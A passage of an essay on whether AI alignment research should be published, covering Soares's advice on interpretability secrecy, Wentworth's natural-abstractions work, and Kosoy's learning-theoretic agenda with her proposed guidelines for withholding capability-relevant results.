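Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but advised researchers to keep it private once their understanding could significantly advance the capability frontier. He guessed that the field wasn't close to that point and still needed to grow, and secrecy would slow that growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded enough to matter, it would stumble on serious capability gains before it saved anyone. He suggested that researchers at different organizations share results freely within a network whose members had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He left researchers to weigh the tradeoffs themselves, and thought it was much more important to keep outright capability research private.

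One commenter replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for insights, when much of it is building tools, which improve through use. Early cars went through many rounds of small changes, and thousands of people improved the software libraries behind deep learning by complaining about problems and fixing them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models.

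Wentworth's theory so far consists of insights. The reply is therefore a weak argument against keeping a new theorem private, because ten people can check a proof. If the theory ever yields the thermometer, an instrument for reading networks, the reply becomes much stronger, because the instrument has to work on thousands of networks its inventors never tried. Wentworth made a similar distinction when he said that the interpretability tools need to spread widely but much of the theory behind them doesn't.

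Soares's advice would start to apply at about the same time. A working thermometer would be this programme's first result with an obvious use in making AI more capable, and the first that needs many users. Sharing it within his closed network might be a reasonable compromise while researchers find out what it can do, though far fewer people would use it than after a public release.

The programme is still some way from having to make that choice. In 2021 Wentworth hoped that within months he could demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions. He later reported that attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, basically did not work, but that a more limited calculation inside an image-generating network went quite well. At the end of 2025 he was still asking how networks represent the structure of the world.

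While that question stays open, the theory can't do much harm or much good. An engineer can't find the concept of "tree" in a network to repair it, and a safety researcher can't find the concept of "what the operator wants" either. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained the problem using modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to have separable parts. If researchers start from the wrong definition, they get theorems that assume a lot and prove little, which help neither companies nor safety researchers.

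A commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) made the same point about interpretability in general. The commenter wrote that current tools had almost no effect on capability because they weren't good yet. A tool would have a large effect, the commenter argued, if it let someone understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to rewrite it by hand as ordinary code. The commenter thought serious progress on alignment needed tools that good. But repairing one garbled concept takes much less understanding than trusting a whole network with a new goal, so a half-finished theory could help capability before it helps alignment.

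## The learning-theoretic agenda: Kosoy's theory and her limits on disclosure

Vanessa Kosoy starts from a mathematical description of a perfect agent and tries to turn it into a theory of agents that could exist, whereas Wentworth studies concepts that trained networks may already contain. Kosoy calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda because it borrows its tools from the mathematics of machine learning. She first described it in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she wrote that she mostly stood by the original.

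### AIXI and its gaps

The perfect agent is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. It drops the programs that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest.

Nobody can build AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all, so no computer can work out the weights AIXI needs. AIXI would also be dangerous, since it would pursue whatever reward it was given. In an interview with Will Petillo from around the start of 2024, Kosoy called it "very, very, very not safe".

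Her 2023 post lists five main gaps in the theory:

- Computation: real agents have limited time and memory. Kosoy hopes to find a "frugal universal prior", a set of starting beliefs rich enough to describe the real world and structured enough for an agent to learn from efficiently.
- Guarantees: AIXI does well on average across imaginable worlds, which doesn't show that it would do well in ours.
- Values: AIXI cares only about its own observations, but a person can care how many people have malaria without ever meeting them.
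- Point of view: AIXI looks for simple descriptions of what it sees, while physicists look for simple laws about particles. Those laws would be horribly complicated if someone rewrote them as predictions about the colours on one person's retina.
- Recognizing agents: the theory should identify which systems are agents and what they want, so that an AI could learn values from people.

Filling the first two gaps would help anyone who wants a better learner. Filling the gap about values looks more like pure safety work, although a company would also like an AI that can pursue goals it can't directly observe.

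### Regret bounds

Regret is how much a learning agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start, and a regret bound is a proved limit on that loss. Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar 60% of the time and another pays a dollar 40% of the time. A player who tries the worse machine 100 times before giving up on it loses about 20 dollars compared with one who always played the better machine, whether the game lasts 1,000 rounds or 10,000. Many bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so when a game is 100 times as long, the limit on total regret is ten times as high and the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth.

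Kosoy wants such bounds because they show how much data an agent needs. If an AI is supposed to learn human values, its designers should know whether it can learn them in a practical amount of time. A company could use the same mathematics to choose the training method that needs the least data.

The usual bounds fail in some very simple situations. Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a lifetime of rewards and the other to nothing. It can't find out which is which without going through one, so no useful bound covers both possibilities. Kosoy calls irreversible choices like this traps.

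Passwords cause a different problem, because they make the bound large even when the environment is simple to describe. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but it has about a million possible values, so guessing it takes around half a million attempts on average. No agent could do better, which is why Kosoy thinks the fault lies in how researchers define the guarantee.

### Infra-Bayesianism

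Learning theory for agents that act usually assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, but an agent smaller than its world can't simulate all of it. Other agents make the problem worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither ever finishes.

Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by allowing incomplete hypotheses. Each one is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best worst case within the set.

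Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5, or a bet that pays 1 with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. In the worst case the bet is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the sure payoff. An agent that had to use a single probability might choose the middle of the range, 0.55, and take the bet. If evidence narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.8, the infra-Bayesian agent will also bet, because the bet is now worth at least 0.55.

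If the true chance was 0.8 all along, this caution makes the agent perform much worse than it could have, but the agent's guarantee holds as long as the truth lies somewhere in the range. A warehouse robot might have an exact model of how its wheels respond and almost no information about where the staff will walk, and still be guaranteed a minimum level of performance. That would be useful for safety, and it would also make the robots easier to sell.

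The theory is still far from being applicable to robots. Kosoy told Petillo she was about to publish precise bounds for "some very simple, special case". The author page *Vanessa Kosoy* lists another paper on infra-Bayesian decisions, dated April 2025, that gives regret bounds for a more general class of problems.

### Three paths to impact

Kosoy described three ways her theory might eventually affect real AI systems. In the first, someone develops a theory of deep learning, and researchers combine it with her theory of agents to work out whether a trained network is safe. Nobody can yet explain why deep learning works so well. Theorems show that learning arbitrary data is infeasible, so the real world must have some property that makes it learnable. Kosoy suspects that this property has to do with how the world is made of parts. Engineers found most details of modern networks by trial and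 error. If they understood this property, they could presumably design networks to exploit it.

The second path is to design completely new algorithms that people understand from the start. This seems the most direct route to spillover. An algorithm that learned as well as deep learning and came with proofs about its behaviour would appeal to every AI company. No company would have to give it the goal the safety researchers intended.

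On the third path, the theory covers only simplified algorithms, and engineers design practical ones by analogy. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, which keeps a table rating every action in every situation. If a move is rated 5, earns 1 point, and leads to a position whose best move is rated 6, the program raises the 5 part of the way towards 7. Mathematicians have proved that this works under suitable conditions. For tasks such as video games the table would be impossibly large, so deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network. The proofs no longer apply, but DeepMind used the method to train a program that played Atari games from the screen. Kosoy offers this as a model of how theory could guide the design of safe AI, but in this example theory made AI more capable.

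Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, makes a related point in a review posted under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Ogren thinks people are much more likely to use parts of the agenda in an ad hoc way than to complete it and build a provably aligned AI. Ogren had safety researchers in mind, but anyone can use those parts.

### Why a safe AI has to be powerful

Kosoy told Petillo that a program which does nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't help, because somebody else can still build a dangerous superintelligence. She wants AI systems that can defend against dangerous ones. These defensive systems would need superhuman ability to model the world and make long-term plans, and the same abilities would make a hostile AI dangerous.

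In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she uses this to explain why every basic question about agents matters for safety. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it is probably unaligned. This is because alignment is a small target, and the designers are likely to miss it if something important is happening that they can't account for.

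If she is right, researchers can't make the theory harmless by leaving out the parts about competence, because a defensive AI needs those parts. In Physicalist Superimitation, her proposal for an aligned AI, the AI would treat its user as a computation that the universe is running, identify that computation, infer what the user values, and act on those values. The method for identifying the user probably adds little to an AI's general power, while an efficient way of learning about the world would add a great deal. The proposal needs both, so if a cautious researcher published only the identification method, outsiders could hardly judge whether the proposal would work.

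Kosoy has a reason to think that theory helps safety more than capability. Like MIRI in "Embedded Curiosities", she thinks brute force can produce capable agents without any theory. She adds, following Soares, that nothing similar leads them to human values. That is plausible, though theory could still speed up capability.

In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she also objects to the "incrementalist" approach, in which developers first find a way to make AI more capable and then look for a way to align the result. She prefers a "conservative" approach, which she thinks a competent civilization would follow because it avoids unnecessary risks.

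### What Kosoy has said about spillover

In September 2020, Kosoy asked alignment researchers to agree on guidelines for results that turn out to have significant implications for capability. She said she had no good answers and wanted to start a debate, but she suggested that a result that brings powerful AI closer may still be worth publishing if it makes a good outcome more likely. She also said researchers should usually not start work that they would have to keep secret, although they sometimes discover the danger only later.

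She also thought the right amount of secrecy would change over time. While no single group can reach safe AGI alone, progress depends on many groups, so they should publish most results. Once a group might be able to do so, it has stronger reasons for secrecy.

In the comments she suggested judging a result on three scales:

- how far it goes towards supplying something that AI still lacks
- how close it is to a practical method
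- how surprising it is, from a synthesis of known ideas to something completely out of the blue

Another commenter proposed a simpler rule, to publish anything with a better ratio of alignment to capability than the rest of the world's research. Kosoy replied that this rule can mislead someone whose work usually has a much better ratio than the world's. As an invented example, suppose the rest of the world produces 1 unit of alignment progress and 10 of capability a year, and her usual work adds 1 more unit of alignment. One year she also finds a result worth 0.3 units of alignment and 2 of capability. Its ratio is 0.15, which is better than the world's 0.1. But with her usual work included, the yearly totals are 2 units of alignment and 10 of capability. Publishing the result would therefore bring alignment forward by 0.15 years and dangerous AI forward by 0.2, so she should keep it private.

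When someone objected that the wider machine-learning community ought to help write such guidelines, Kosoy said she meant them for her own research and for others who shared her concerns. She believed most of that community's work was actively harmful, and wrote, "It is from them that I want to withhold things." The guidelines would be voluntary, though people who pledged to follow them might earn enough trust to see some unpublished work.

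### Open theory, private guesses

As far as outsiders can tell, Kosoy does most of her work openly. She published on infra-Bayesianism while MIRI, which supported her, kept most of its research private. She put her lectures online in October 2024. ALTER, a nonprofit where she directs AI research, has offered a prize for work on the agenda, and she has taught it to new researchers through the training programme MATS. She says the agenda has more problems ready to work on than people to work on them. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a public funding request, sought money to hire a third researcher for her group, CORAL, but raised nothing.

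In the interview, however, Kosoy didn't want to speculate about what would make AI more powerful, because "it's not good information to have out there". Petillo had suggested that developers might make language models more powerful by adding something like reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Kosoy said that sounded about right, began to name an alternative, and stopped.

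The first of Kosoy's three scales requires a list of what AI still lacks, and in her 2020 comments she warned that publishing such a list might itself be dangerous. A commenter who had worked on infra-Bayesianism said that while writing up the theory, they came across ideas they could have found months earlier if a time traveller had told them the right three sentences. A short remark about what to try next could therefore help a competitor more than a hundred pages of theorems.

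So Kosoy is broadly consistent in publishing abstract mathematics, which scores low on practicality, while withholding guesses about the next practical step. The frugal universal prior is a harder case. Later in the same interview, she said she was looking for a prior that covers a very wide variety of phenomena and has a clever algorithm for learning from it efficiently. AI companies would like to have that too. She may think describing it is harmless because she states a goal without a method, but if she or one of her recruits finds the method, under her own rules they probably shouldn't publish it straight away. The prize and the training also spread the relevant skills to people who have made no promise about what they will publish.

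Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably "multiple decades" away, and that expecting AGI within ten years was "a little extreme". She didn't connect this to her publishing decisions, but by her 2020 reasoning a long wait would favour openness, since no group would be close to finishing alone. The estimate predates the AI systems that have solved major open problems in mathematics, so it only weakly supports openness now.

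One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that automated alignment researchers should work on the problems Kosoy set out. If these researchers can solve those problems, other AI systems could probably apply her published theorems in practice too.
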